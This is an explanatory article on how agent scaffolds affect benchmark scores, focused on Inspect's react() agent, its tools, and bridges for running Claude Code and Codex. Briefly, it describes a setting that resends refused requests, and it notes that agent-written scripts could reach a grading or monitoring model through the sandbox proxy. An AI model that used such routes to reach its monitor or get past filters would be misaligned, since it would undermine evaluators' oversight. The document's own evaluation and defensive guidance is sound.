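# Swappable agent scaffolds and bridges to external agents in evaluation harnesses

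## What a scaffold is and why a score depends on it

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a command, and it keeps no memory between calls. The program, called the scaffold, sends the model instructions, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results and calls it again until the task is done or a limit is reached. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for programming. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. They often publish the result under the model's name alone, although the same model can score very differently in another scaffold.

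Software such as Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets a researcher vary the scaffold while keeping the tasks and scoring the same. The scaffold can be one of Inspect's own or an outside product such as Claude Code, which connects to Inspect through code called a bridge.

### One task, from prompt to score

A capture-the-flag task is a hacking exercise in which the goal is to find a secret string, the flag, somewhere on a computer. UK AISI's *Agent Basics*, a page of Inspect's documentation, sets one up with `basic_agent()`, an older built-in scaffold. Inspect reads the task from a file, starts a sandbox (an isolated container for the agent's commands), and then runs the scaffold.

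The scaffold's first message tells the model that it is playing capture the flag on an Ubuntu machine, asks for some reasoning before each action, and names a submit function for the answer. The model gets two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python, each with a time limit of 180 seconds. It replies with a little reasoning and a request, such as a command to list a directory. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation, and the model replies again. This cycle is the ReAct (reasoning and acting) loop.

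When a file is missing or a command times out, Inspect by default passes the error message to the model, which can then try something else. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, it gets a message urging it to continue. This scaffold accepts up to three submissions, checks each against the task's scorer, and reports any wrong flag to the model. The run ends when the model submits a correct flag or a third wrong one, when the conversation reaches thirty messages, or when it becomes too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Inspect then checks whether the final answer contains the flag.

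Changing almost any of these settings might well have changed the score. For example, a model that finds the flag on 40% of independent attempts scores 40% when the scaffold allows one submission, and the same model scores 1 − 0.6³, about 78%, when it allows three. Attempts within one conversation are not really independent, so the true gain would differ.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six parts: what the agent observes, how its context is put together, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and the checks on the agent's work. Context matters more as runs get longer. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold's role formally. Let *s*ₜ be the agent's full state at step *t*, including stored memory. The scaffold builds a context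 *c*(*s*ₜ) from that state, and the model draws its next action from a probability distribution π(*a*ₜ | *c*(*s*ₜ)). The model has access only to *c*(*s*ₜ), so if the scaffold trims the line of output that held the flag, the model cannot use it without running the command again.

Zhang and colleagues also call error recovery a property of the scaffold, not the model. That seems too strong. The scaffold determines whether the model receives an error message, but two models may respond quite differently to the same message.

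### Scaffold and evaluation harness

A separate layer of software, the evaluation harness, reads the task file, starts the sandbox, records the run and scores it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between an evaluation harness, which runs tests from end to end, and an "agent harness (or scaffold)", which enables a model to act as an agent. Inspect is an evaluation harness and Claude Code is a scaffold. In Inspect, the scaffold and the scorer are separate settings of a task, so a researcher can replace the scaffold without changing the scorer. The separation is not complete, since the capture-the-flag scaffold calls the scorer in the middle of a run.

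Many papers use "harness" for the scaffold, for the evaluation software, or for both. Papers from 2026 with "harness" in the title are often about scaffolds. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), records a broad use, in which the harness is everything except the model, and a narrower one, in which the harness is the loop and the scaffolding is the instructions and tools. It also lists "eval harness". Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that the literature treats "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms.

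### A score belongs to a pair

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as a function of the model and what they call the harness, here called the scaffold. The score *B*(*M*, *S*) is the share of tasks that model *M* solves in scaffold *S*, averaged over many runs. The example below illustrates this with two models, two scaffolds and invented numbers.

| Invented scores (% of tasks solved) | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Gain from Scaffold 2 |
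|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Model B | 40 | 66 | +26 |
| A's lead over B | +10 | −4 | −14 |

Averaged over both scaffolds, A scores 56 and B scores 53, so the model effect is 3 points in A's favour. The scaffold effect, the average gain from switching to Scaffold 2, is 19 points. The corner cell shows the interaction, the part of the result specific to particular pairings of model and scaffold. B gains 14 points more from the switch than A does, so A's lead shrinks by that amount.

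If B had also gained 12 points, it would have reached 52, and A would have led by 10 in either scaffold. As Hardy and colleagues point out, an effect that all models share doesn't change their order. An interaction can change it, but doesn't always. If B had gained 19 points, it would have reached 59, and A would still have led by 3. The ranking reverses only when the interaction favors the trailing model and is larger than the lead, as it is here, where the interaction is 14 points and the lead is 10.

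*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases among public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix. The scaffold epam-ai-run beat another, SWE-agent, by 95 issues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, an interaction that changed the size of the lead but not the order. Against a third scaffold, Agentless, the order of the scaffolds flipped between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with an interaction of about 15 percentage points. Because the better scaffold depended on the model, no fixed correction for scaffold could put those models on one scale. Six of the nine interactions tested remained statistically significant after a correction for running many tests. However, the submissions came from different teams, who put in different amounts of effort and may have tuned a scaffold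 to one model, so the data cannot isolate the scaffold's effect.

However, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that, across eight benchmarks, changing the scaffold shifted scores but roughly preserved the ranking. The paper offers two possible reasons: it is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model past a much stronger one, and most scaffolds may not be tuned to one family of models.

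The two findings are probably compatible, because whether two models swap places depends on the gap between their scores. Across a wide field most gaps are large and the order holds, but near the top they can be tiny. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of the same benchmark, on which the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% in that scaffold to 55.4% in Claude Code. The other five might have gained as much, so this doesn't prove a reversal, but modest differences in how much each model gains could reorder the whole group.

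### Reruns

To interpret a difference between two scores, one has to know how much a score varies between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this with three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words). Each combination was run ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

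The spread remained even at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic, because the servers that run models introduce small numerical differences. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. After that, each new step built on a different history, and the agents ended up with different solution strategies.

Suppose single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical value in that study. If the errors are independent, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so a gap must reach roughly 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. An interaction combines four scores, so its standard deviation is 1.5 × √4 = 3 points, and the threshold rises to about 6. Averaging five runs per cell divides both thresholds by √5, to about 1.9 and 2.7 points.

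If each cell in the invented table came from one run, the 14-point interaction and A's 10-point lead in Scaffold 1 are both reliable by this standard. B's 4-point lead in Scaffold 2 is borderline, and without it the ranking does not reverse. It is therefore easier to show that a score depends on the scaffold than to show that the ranking does.

Scaffold effects are much harder to separate from noise on small benchmarks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o was level with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one value of a scaffold setting, level with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 under another, and last under a third. But the test had only 15 tasks, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points, and noise alone could produce similar changes in rank.

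The number of reruns needed depends on the tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find and operate specialist scientific models, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others, and they concluded that a reliable comparison takes about five runs. Some of this variation may come from agents working close to the time limits, which were 5 to 20 minutes.

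A resubmission to a leaderboard is a weaker check than a true rerun. Liu and colleagues found five model-scaffold pairs with more than one entry, and the median spread within a pair was 5.4 points. Three entries for epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 issues. The scaffold probably changed between submissions while its name stayed the same, since chance alone does not produce a spread that large.

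### Two questions a score may answer

An agent evaluation may compare two models under equal conditions or measure what one model can do at its best. The second purpose is the natural one for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) assigns each purpose its own kind of scaffold.

To compare models under equal conditions, evaluators fix the tasks, scoring and budget and run every model in the same scaffold, or in a small set of scaffolds chosen beforehand. With a reference scaffold *S*₀, they compare *B*(A, *S*₀) with *B*(B, *S*₀). The result is clean but, as Zhang and colleagues stress, it holds only for *S*₀. In the invented table, A wins if the reference is Scaffold 1 and B wins if it is Scaffold 2. Zhang and colleagues instead propose running a grid of at least two models by two scaffolds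 and reporting the interaction along with the scores.

The other question calls for elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. The goal is to find the maximum of *B*(*M*, *S*) over all the scaffolds a capable user might build. Nobody can try them all, so the best score found is a lower bound on that maximum. The score from a shared scaffold can be well below it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold used compaction, which shortens the history of a run while keeping what the task needs. A reference scaffold without compaction would have understated what the model could do. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, describes published scores in general as mixing what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do.

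An evaluator who looks for the best scaffold by trying ten on the same tasks, then reports the top score, will tend to report a lucky run. Government AI institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the European Union, published guidance on this in 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another. It also says that scoring should always be uniform, but that how uniform the earlier steps are should depend on the purpose of the test. The guidance formally excludes agents, though it says that much of it carries over to them.

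OpenAI has a stake in which scaffold evaluators use. It asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least as a baseline, and it suggests Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing different companies' coding agents. All models would then get the same tools and the same loop, but OpenAI's models would be running in a scaffold built by their own maker. Whether that counts as equal conditions depends on how much the scaffold's effect on scores varies between models.

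The same difficulty arises between studies. Suppose one team uses only Scaffold 1 and finds A ahead of B by 10 points, while another uses only Scaffold 2 and finds B ahead by 4. A reader who compares A's 50 from the first study with B's 66 from the second sees B ahead by 16 points, a gap that neither study found. Each team controlled its scaffold, but scores from the two studies still can't be compared directly because the scaffolds differed.

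## Inspect's built-in ReAct agent and its standard tools

Two teams could avoid that problem by running the same scaffold, such as Inspect's `react()`. Researchers still have to choose its tools, the number of submissions and what happens when the conversation gets too long, so two studies that both name `react()` may have run quite different agents.

### The idea behind ReAct

The paper that gave the loop its name, *ReAct* (2022), starts from an agent that picks each action from a fixed set *A*, such as looking up an encyclopedia page or picking up an object in a text game. It enlarges that set to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a thought, changes nothing in the environment but stays in the conversation, where it influences the next step. The model learned the format from a few examples in the prompt, in which people had written their thoughts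 alongside their actions. With these examples, mixing thoughts and actions beat earlier methods that used only thoughts or only actions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. In AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, the model's success depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could reduce its success.

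That criticism applies less directly to Inspect, because the default prompt of `react()` contains no worked examples. Inspect keeps the loop and asks the model to reason before acting. Today's models also learn to reason and call tools during training, so the gains reported in 2022 are a poor guide to how much the loop helps now.

### What `react()` does, step by step

Inspect begins a run with a system prompt that combines the researcher's own instructions with a default text, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*. The default text instructs the model to aim for the best possible answer, reason before acting, explain how each tool call fits its plan, and report its answer through a tool named `submit()`. Researchers who supply only task instructions keep all of the default text unless they explicitly switch parts of it off.

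Then the ReAct loop starts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Agents* gives a minimal version of the loop in a few lines of Python. This version stops the first time the model replies without calling a tool.

That stopping rule causes problems because models sometimes say they will call a tool but don't. `react()` therefore treats the work as finished only when the model calls `submit()`. If the model stops calling tools before then, `react()` sends it a message telling it to continue or submit. Researchers can change that message, or write a function that decides after every step whether to continue. If they turn off `submit()`, the run ends as soon as the model stops calling tools, which would probably lower the score of a model that tends to stop early.

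By default the first submission is final. If the researcher allows more attempts, the task's scorer checks each one, as in the capture-the-flag run, and only a score of 1.0 counts as correct. The UK AI Security Institute compares this to an engineer who tries several fixes for a bug and has tests to check them. The comparison is fair when a real user would have such tests, but much less fair for a question whose answer the user doesn't know. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses a new option each time succeeds 25% of the time with one attempt and 75% with three.

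Another setting, `retry_refusals`, resends a request that the model has refused. It is off by default and works only when the reply has the stop reason "content_filter", so a refusal in ordinary prose doesn't trigger it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), responses under OpenAI's biological-risk policy made the whole sample fail before version 0.3.274, released on 1 October 2026, and since then they have counted as content-filter stops. This could matter on tests of dangerous capabilities, where filters are presumably triggered more often.

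Long runs can fill the model's context window. By default `react()` then ends the run and notes the reason in the log. Researchers have two ways round this:

- **Truncation** shortens the conversation by roughly 30% when it overflows. The removed messages no longer count towards the message limit, so a run can go on for longer than the limit suggests.
- **Compaction** usually acts before the window is full. One strategy clears old tool results and keeps only the most recent, for example the last three. Another replaces older history with a summary once the conversation reaches a set share of the window, for example 80%.

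Compaction changes only what the model receives. The log keeps the full history.

The same code and settings may give the model different text in different versions of Inspect. Version 0.3.264, from September 2026, made compaction summaries more detailed and kept code snippets in them. Version 0.3.278, from October, fixed a counting error that had made compaction start too early with OpenAI's reasoning models.

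### The older `basic_agent()`

The capture-the-flag run described earlier used `basic_agent()`, an earlier agent that works much like `react()` but handles message limits differently. `basic_agent()` has its own message limit. Safety's *Inspect-ai*, a security company's copy of the changelog, records that from version 0.3.40 this limit defaulted to the task's limit, or to 50 messages if the task had none. `react()` has no such setting, so any limit has to come from the task or the code that runs the agent. A team that replaced `basic_agent()` with `react()` and changed nothing else could remove a 50-message cap without noticing.

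### Replacing the scaffold

In Inspect, a task has a dataset, a scorer and a "solver", which is the part that produces the answer. A scaffold goes in the solver slot:

```python
@task
def find_flag():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("flags.json"),
        solver=react(tools=[bash(), python()]),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=100,
    )

# the task's own scaffold
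eval(find_flag(), model=MODEL)

# another scaffold, same dataset and scorer
eval(find_flag(), model=MODEL,
     solver=deepagent(tools=[bash(), python()]))
```

The second call replaces `react()` with `deepagent()`, a more elaborate built-in scaffold. The questions, scorer, sandbox and message limit stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute's main *Inspect* documentation lists other scaffolds that can replace `react()`, including ones that researchers write themselves. Claude Code and Codex can also replace it, through the Inspect SWE package.

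This one-line replacement changes several things. The defaults below come from *inspect_ai.agent*, the UK AI Security Institute's reference page for both functions.

| Default | `react()` | `deepagent()` |
|---|---|---|
| Tools besides the researcher's own | `submit()` | `submit()`, memory, a to-do list, delegation to subagents |
| Subagents | None | Research, planning and general |
| Submissions | 1 | 1 |
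| Retries after a refusal | None | 3 |
| Compaction | None | Automatic |

If `deepagent()` scored higher than `react()`, the gain could come from its subagents, or just from extra retries after refusals and compaction that allows longer runs. To measure what delegation adds, a researcher would first need to give `react()` the same retries and compaction.

### The standard tools

`react()` supplies only the `submit()` tool, so the researcher chooses any others. Inspect offers a standard set. The table draws on the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Tools* and, for the default time limits, its *inspect_ai.tool*.

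| Tool | Where it runs | What persists between calls | Default time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bash()` | Sandbox | Files and background processes | None |
| `bash_session()` | Sandbox | Files and the shell itself | Waits up to 30 seconds for output |
| `python()` | Sandbox | Files | None |
| `text_editor()` | Sandbox | Files | 180 seconds |
| `web_browser()` (deprecated) | Sandbox | The browser process | None listed |
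| `web_search()` | A search company's servers | Nothing in the sandbox | None listed |

Inspect also caps the length of tool results, so if a command prints a long file, the model sees only part of it. According to Safety, version 0.3.31 introduced this cap with a default of 16 kilobytes, or roughly 4,000 tokens of English text.

**Bash.** Each call to `bash()` opens a fresh shell. If the model changes directory in one call, the next call still starts in the original directory, although any files the model has written remain. With no time limit, a command that waits for keyboard input can hold up the run until some other limit ends it. The `background` option only adds text to the tool's description advising the model to start slow commands in the background and check on them later.

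`bash_session()` keeps one shell open, so the working directory and environment variables carry over. The model can also type into a running program, for instance to answer a password prompt. If no output arrives within 30 seconds, the tool returns an empty string and the model has to call it again. Waiting for a slow build therefore uses up messages, which puts the model at a disadvantage under a strict message limit.

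`python()` runs each piece of code as a separate script. Files remain after the script ends, but variables are lost, and the model receives only what the script prints. `code_execution()` instead runs Python on the model provider's servers, where neither variables nor files persist between calls. If a provider has no such service, Inspect by default falls back to `python()` in the sandbox, so two models given `code_execution()` may be working in different environments.

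`text_editor()` lets the model view, create and change files. Its format follows a tool that Anthropic defined for its own models. Inspect gives Claude Anthropic's native definition and gives other models a general one. Claude may have been trained on the native version, which would give it a small advantage, though none of the studies below measured this.

**Web browser.** `web_browser()` is a group of tools for opening pages, clicking links and filling in forms. Inspect deprecated it in version 0.3.272, on 28 September 2026. It now logs a warning when a model calls it, and UK AISI plans to remove it in a future release. The changelog lists no removal up to version 0.3.287, on 31 October, so older evaluations that depend on the browser should still run. *Standard Tools* no longer includes it, but the set still has `computer()`, which gives the model a desktop with Firefox installed.

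The **web search** tool is the one most likely to differ between models in the same study. It can use an outside service (Tavily, Exa or Google's Programmable Search Engine) or the model provider's own built-in search. With `web_search()` and no further settings, Inspect uses the built-in search, so GPT models search through OpenAI, Claude through Anthropic and Gemini through Google. With `web_search(["openai", "tavily"])`, GPT models use OpenAI's search and all other models use Tavily.

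The same code gives different models different search results. If GPT beats Claude by five points on a research task, OpenAI's search engine may account for some of the gap. This may be acceptable in a study of complete products, since customers get the model and the search together. To compare the models themselves, a researcher needs to specify one outside search service for all of them.

Search results can depend on the model under test even when they come from an outside service. With the Google option, a language model judges which results are relevant, and by default Inspect uses the model under test for this. A weaker model may then get worse results and also make worse use of them. Researchers can avoid the difference in results by assigning one fixed model to judge relevance.

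Gemini 3 and later models can combine built-in search with ordinary tools such as `bash()`, but Gemini 2.x models cannot, and Inspect raises an error if a researcher tries. A study that gives both generations search alongside such tools would need an outside search service for the older models. Unless it uses the same service for the newer models, part of any improvement between generations could come from the difference in search.

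### Is `react()` a good baseline?

The UK AI Security Institute recommends using ReAct as a baseline for more complex agents, and says it is surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that does better across varied tasks. It gave similar advice about `basic_agent()`, calling it a sound basis for comparing models over time and across providers. The pages that give this advice cite no experiments.

Component studies test part of this advice. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a scaffold with a ReAct loop in every setting and varied the parts around it. The results show how much depends on the choices that `react()` leaves to the researcher, but not whether the loop beats other designs.

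One experiment compared a full tool set with bash alone, using four models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The full set added tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages.

| Tasks solved (%), full set → bash only | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 → 10.2 | 13.5 → 3.4 |
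| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 → 42.4 | 28.1 → 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 → 69.4 | 44.9 → 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 → 45.4 | 37.1 → 43.8 |

The smallest model lost more than half its score without the extra tools, and the largest gained a little. Four of the eight differences were statistically significant: both results for the 30B model, and the SWE-bench results for the 550B model and Mistral. Mistral's 6.7-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to only six tasks.

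On SWE-bench, Mistral led the 550B model by 2.8 points with the full tool set and trailed it by 24 points with bash alone. That 26.8-point change is far larger than the 6 or so points that chance could plausibly produce with one run per cell. The 2.8-point lead is within the noise, so the ranking did not clearly reverse. Still, two research teams could both correctly report using a ReAct agent and reach different conclusions, because the models would look about equal with the full set and the 550B model would look far better with only bash.

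Two different failures in the run records may explain this. Without the file tools, the 30B model kept calling tools that were no longer available, and 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such calls. A scaffold that returned an error and asked the model to continue might have saved some of these runs. Mistral never edited a file in about a third of its bash-only runs on SWE-bench, compared with 1.2% of its runs with the full set of tools. With the full set, it used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench. That is consistent with Mistral doing much worse without the file tools on SWE-bench but no worse on Terminal-Bench.

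Besides more tools, the full set came with different instructions, a rule that the model must read a file before editing it, and automatic checks for errors after edits to Python files. Some of its advantage for weaker models may have come from those checks.

Bash alone was often cheaper as well. It cut the 550B model's cost per task on SWE-bench from $2.33 to $1.11, partly because the model could combine several operations in one command. The 30B model's cost also fell, from 9 cents to 3, but mostly because its runs ended early.

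*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that capable models do as well with bash alone, at lower cost. That is true of the 550B model, but Mistral, which had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models with the full tool set, lost 23 points with bash alone. A model seems to need both general capability and skill at doing this kind of work through a shell.

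Other studies found smaller effects on scores. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared six interfaces that gave a model roughly the same abilities, including bash alone, bash with simple file tools, and Python alone. They ran three models ten times on each of 65 software issues with each interface, for 11,700 runs in total. Each model solved a similar share of the issues with all six interfaces.

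Xu and colleagues did find a change in consistency, which they measured as the chance that a model solves the same issue in every one of *k* attempts. For the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, adding simple file tools to bash raised the chance of solving an issue in all nine attempts from 2.0% to 9.4%. Consistency can rise while the average stays the same if the successes become concentrated on the same tasks. For example, an agent that solves each of two tasks half the time averages 50% and has about a 3% chance of solving a given task five times in a row. An agent that always solves one task and never the other also averages 50%, but its chance of five successes in a row, averaged across both tasks, is 50%.

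Python alone gave scores similar to bash's but used 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. A scratchpad for thoughts, similar to Inspect's `think()` tool, made little difference.

Differences in study design and models may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 15-point loss that Fan and colleagues found for their 30B model on SWE-bench. Xu and colleagues kept the abilities nearly equal and changed how they presented them, whereas Fan and colleagues also removed the automatic checks. Qwen3Coder may also be better at working through bash.

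*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with their normal tools, with only bash, and with only a code-execution tool. Pass rates were statistically tied in every comparison, and the cheapest setup depended on both the scaffold and the type of task.

The advantage of bash may extend beyond programming. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared agents using bash with agents limited to predefined tools on office work. The agents using bash scored higher, by a larger margin on the benchmark TheAgentCompany than on APEX-Agents. On APEX-Agents, their lead was larger on tasks that took many calls with the predefined tools. Those tasks may have been harder, or the predefined tools may have suited them poorly.

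Planning tools also help some models more than others. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, removing a tool for keeping a written plan cut the 30B model's SWE-bench score from 25.2% to 13.6%. The other three models scored about the same or slightly higher without it, but two of them, the 550B model and Mistral, cost more to run because they took extra steps to check work they had already done. Inspect's nearest equivalent is the to-do list tool `todo_write()`. *Standard Tools* warns that the tool only adds overhead on simple tasks and that some models fixate on updating the plan.

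Context handling had the largest effect when the context window was small. Fan and colleagues gave the models windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and compared four methods of shortening the history with no shortening. Without shortening, a run ended when the window overflowed, as happens by default in `react()`. On SWE-bench, shortening the history raised the average score by 35.7 points with the smallest window and by 2.7 with the largest. With the smallest window and no shortening, the 550B model, the best in the family, scored lowest because its runs overflowed before it could finish. It solved 6.4% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for the 30B model. With the fullest of the four methods, the 550B model solved 55.6% and the 30B model 21.2%.

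Which method the scaffold used mattered less. With the largest window, the 550B model scored between 65.2% and 67.4% under all four methods. Many current models have windows larger than 128,000 tokens, so the default in `react()` may do no harm on tasks of this length. It probably would do harm on tasks that run for many hours.

These results support starting with a simple loop. Elaborate tool sets often add little, especially for strong models, and Liu and Han's comparison of a bash-only scaffold with two full products found no consistent winner. But `react()` with bash alone is not a neutral test of every model, because some depend on file tools. A safer baseline would be to run each model twice, once with bash alone and once with bash plus the text editor, keeping compaction on both times, and to report both scores.

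### Two studies with the same label

Suppose two studies test the same model on the same software tasks, both describe their scaffold as "Inspect ReAct", and Study 2 reports the higher score. Their settings are invented, but Inspect supports all of them.

| Setting | Study 1 | Study 2 | Likely effect on Study 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 3 | Higher |
| Tools | `bash()` | `bash()`, `python()`, `text_editor()` | Higher or lower, depending on the model |
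| Message limit | 30 | 200 | Higher if the tasks are long |
| Compaction | None | Summary | Higher if runs fill the window, otherwise none |

The message limit may be the most important difference. The system prompt and the task use two messages, and each step normally uses two more, the model's reply and the tool's result. Study 1 therefore allows about 14 steps and Study 2 about 99. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the 120B model took an average of 77 steps on SWE-bench with the full tool set and 101 with bash alone. Almost any run of that length would fail in Study 1. The extra tools also matter more than they appear to in the table, because a model that needs 101 steps with bash might finish within Study 2's limit if it had an editor.

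Compaction would have made almost no difference to Study 1. If each tool result can hold at most 16 kilobytes, 14 results total at most 224 kilobytes, or about 56,000 tokens, which fits easily in a 128,000-token window. In Study 2, 99 results could reach roughly 400,000 tokens, so a run might not finish without compaction. Extra attempts would also have helped little in Study 1, since a model that submits a wrong answer at step 12 has only two steps left to correct it.

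The effects of attempts, tools, messages and compaction depend on one another, so one team's score can't be adjusted to match the other's by adding a separate correction for each setting. To make the scores comparable, one team would have to rerun the model with the other's settings, for which it would need the full `react()` call, the task's limits and the version of Inspect.

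## How Inspect runs Claude Code and Codex in a sandbox

`react()` is part of Inspect, so Inspect runs its loop and makes its model calls directly. Claude Code and Codex are separate programs with their own loops. Each normally runs on a programmer's computer and sends its requests to Anthropic or OpenAI. To test one of them, Inspect leaves the program unchanged and uses code called the bridge to redirect its requests, so that every model call goes through Inspect.

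### One run, request by request

To run the capture-the-flag task in Claude Code, a researcher only has to change the solver to `claude_code()`. This solver comes from Inspect SWE, a package by Meridian Labs.

```python
from inspect_swe import claude_code

@task
def find_flag():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("flags.json"),
        solver=claude_code(),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
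    )

eval(find_flag(), model="anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5")
```

Inspect starts the sandbox as usual. `claude_code()` then uses the sandbox's copy of Claude Code if there is one, and otherwise downloads the current stable version and copies it in, according to Meridian Labs' *Claude Code*. Next, it opens a bridge by calling `sandbox_agent_bridge()`, which starts a proxy inside the sandbox, according to UK AISI's *Agent Bridge*. The proxy is a small server that accepts model requests and passes them on. By default, it listens on port 13131 of `localhost`, an address that only programs in the same sandbox can reach.

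Inspect SWE then launches Claude Code in its unattended mode, with the task as the prompt. An environment variable, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, gives `http://localhost:13131` as the address of Anthropic's API. The first request takes this path:

1. Claude Code sends the request to the proxy in Anthropic's format. It contains Claude Code's own system prompt, the tools on offer and the task.
2. The proxy relays the request to Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox on the host machine.
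3. Inspect calls the model under test and logs the call.
4. The reply goes back through the proxy to Claude Code, again in Anthropic's format. Suppose it asks for a command that lists the home directory.
5. Claude Code runs that command in the sandbox.

The next request contains the conversation so far, including the command's output, and takes the same path. This continues until Claude Code exits. The bridge tracks the conversation as requests pass through it, and at the end Inspect gives the result to the scorer. Inspect logs every model call itself, but its record of what the commands did comes only from Claude Code's reports.

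Researchers can also have Inspect check tool calls before step 4, for example by requiring a person to approve every shell command. If the person rejects one, Inspect sends the rejection to the model and requests a new reply. Claude Code receives only the new reply and never runs the rejected command. Approval rules have covered bridged agents since Inspect version 0.3.254 (8 August 2026).

All of this works in a sandbox with no network connection. Judging by the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, this is probably because the proxy and Inspect exchange files rather than network traffic.

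Claude Code makes background calls outside the main conversation, normally to a smaller model. By default, the bridge sends these calls to the model under test too, so a run of Claude Code with Sonnet in Inspect uses only Sonnet, whereas a customer's installation may use several models. This default suits a test of one model. To reproduce the customer's setup, a researcher can set separate models for background calls and subagents with the `haiku_model` and `subagent_model` options.

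Side calls have also caused errors. OpenCode, another coding agent, makes a separate model call to give each session a title. Before Inspect version 0.3.250, released on 28 July 2026, this call could replace the real conversation in the result that Inspect kept. A scorer looking for the flag might then have found only a title. A further fix on 11 August handled cases where OpenCode had put quotation marks around the task prompt.

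### Why the agent needs no rewriting

Claude Code, Codex and Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, need no changes because each has a setting for its API address. The proxy accepts requests in Anthropic's format, Google's format and two OpenAI formats, so any agent that uses one of them can connect, whatever its programming language.

The format of a request also doesn't determine which model answers it. Inspect can take a request in Anthropic's format, send it to a GPT model and return the answer in the format Claude Code expects. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* says that its agents work with any model. OpenCode, for example, has one option for the model and another, `opencode_model`, for the request format. `opencode_model` defaults to the name of a Claude model, but according to Meridian Labs' *OpenCode*, the calls still go through the bridge to the model the researcher is testing.

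Evaluators can therefore test every combination of model and scaffold, including unusual pairings, as in the invented table at the start. But the results also depend on how well the bridge translates. Newer OpenAI models can receive their tools in a different part of the request from older ones. Before version 0.3.251 (29 July 2026), the bridge dropped tools that Codex declared in this way, so the model received none. A low score from such a run would have been weak evidence about either Codex or the model.

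### Where the API keys stay

Inspect calls the model's provider from the host, so the API key never has to enter the sandbox. This matters in a hacking test, where the model has a shell and a reason to search for secrets. The model can read every file and environment variable in the sandbox without finding a key, unless the researcher puts one there, for instance through the `env` option of `claude_code()`.

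Keeping the key outside the sandbox prevents theft, but code inside can still use the key through the proxy. By default, any process in the sandbox can send requests to the proxy, so a script that the model writes could make its own model calls. The script could reach any model that the researcher has made available to the agent, so UK AISI warns researchers not to make the model that grades or monitors the run available under any name. If the agent asks for a model that isn't available, the bridge sends the request to the model under test and logs a warning.

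### The bridge for Python agents

Many agents are not finished products but Python code that a researcher has written with a framework, such as the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain or Pydantic AI. For these Inspect has a simpler bridge, `agent_bridge()`, which needs neither a proxy nor a sandbox. In outline, the code looks like this:

```python
async with agent_bridge(state) as bridge:
    my_agent = build_agent(model="inspect")
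    await my_agent.run(question)
    return bridge.state
```

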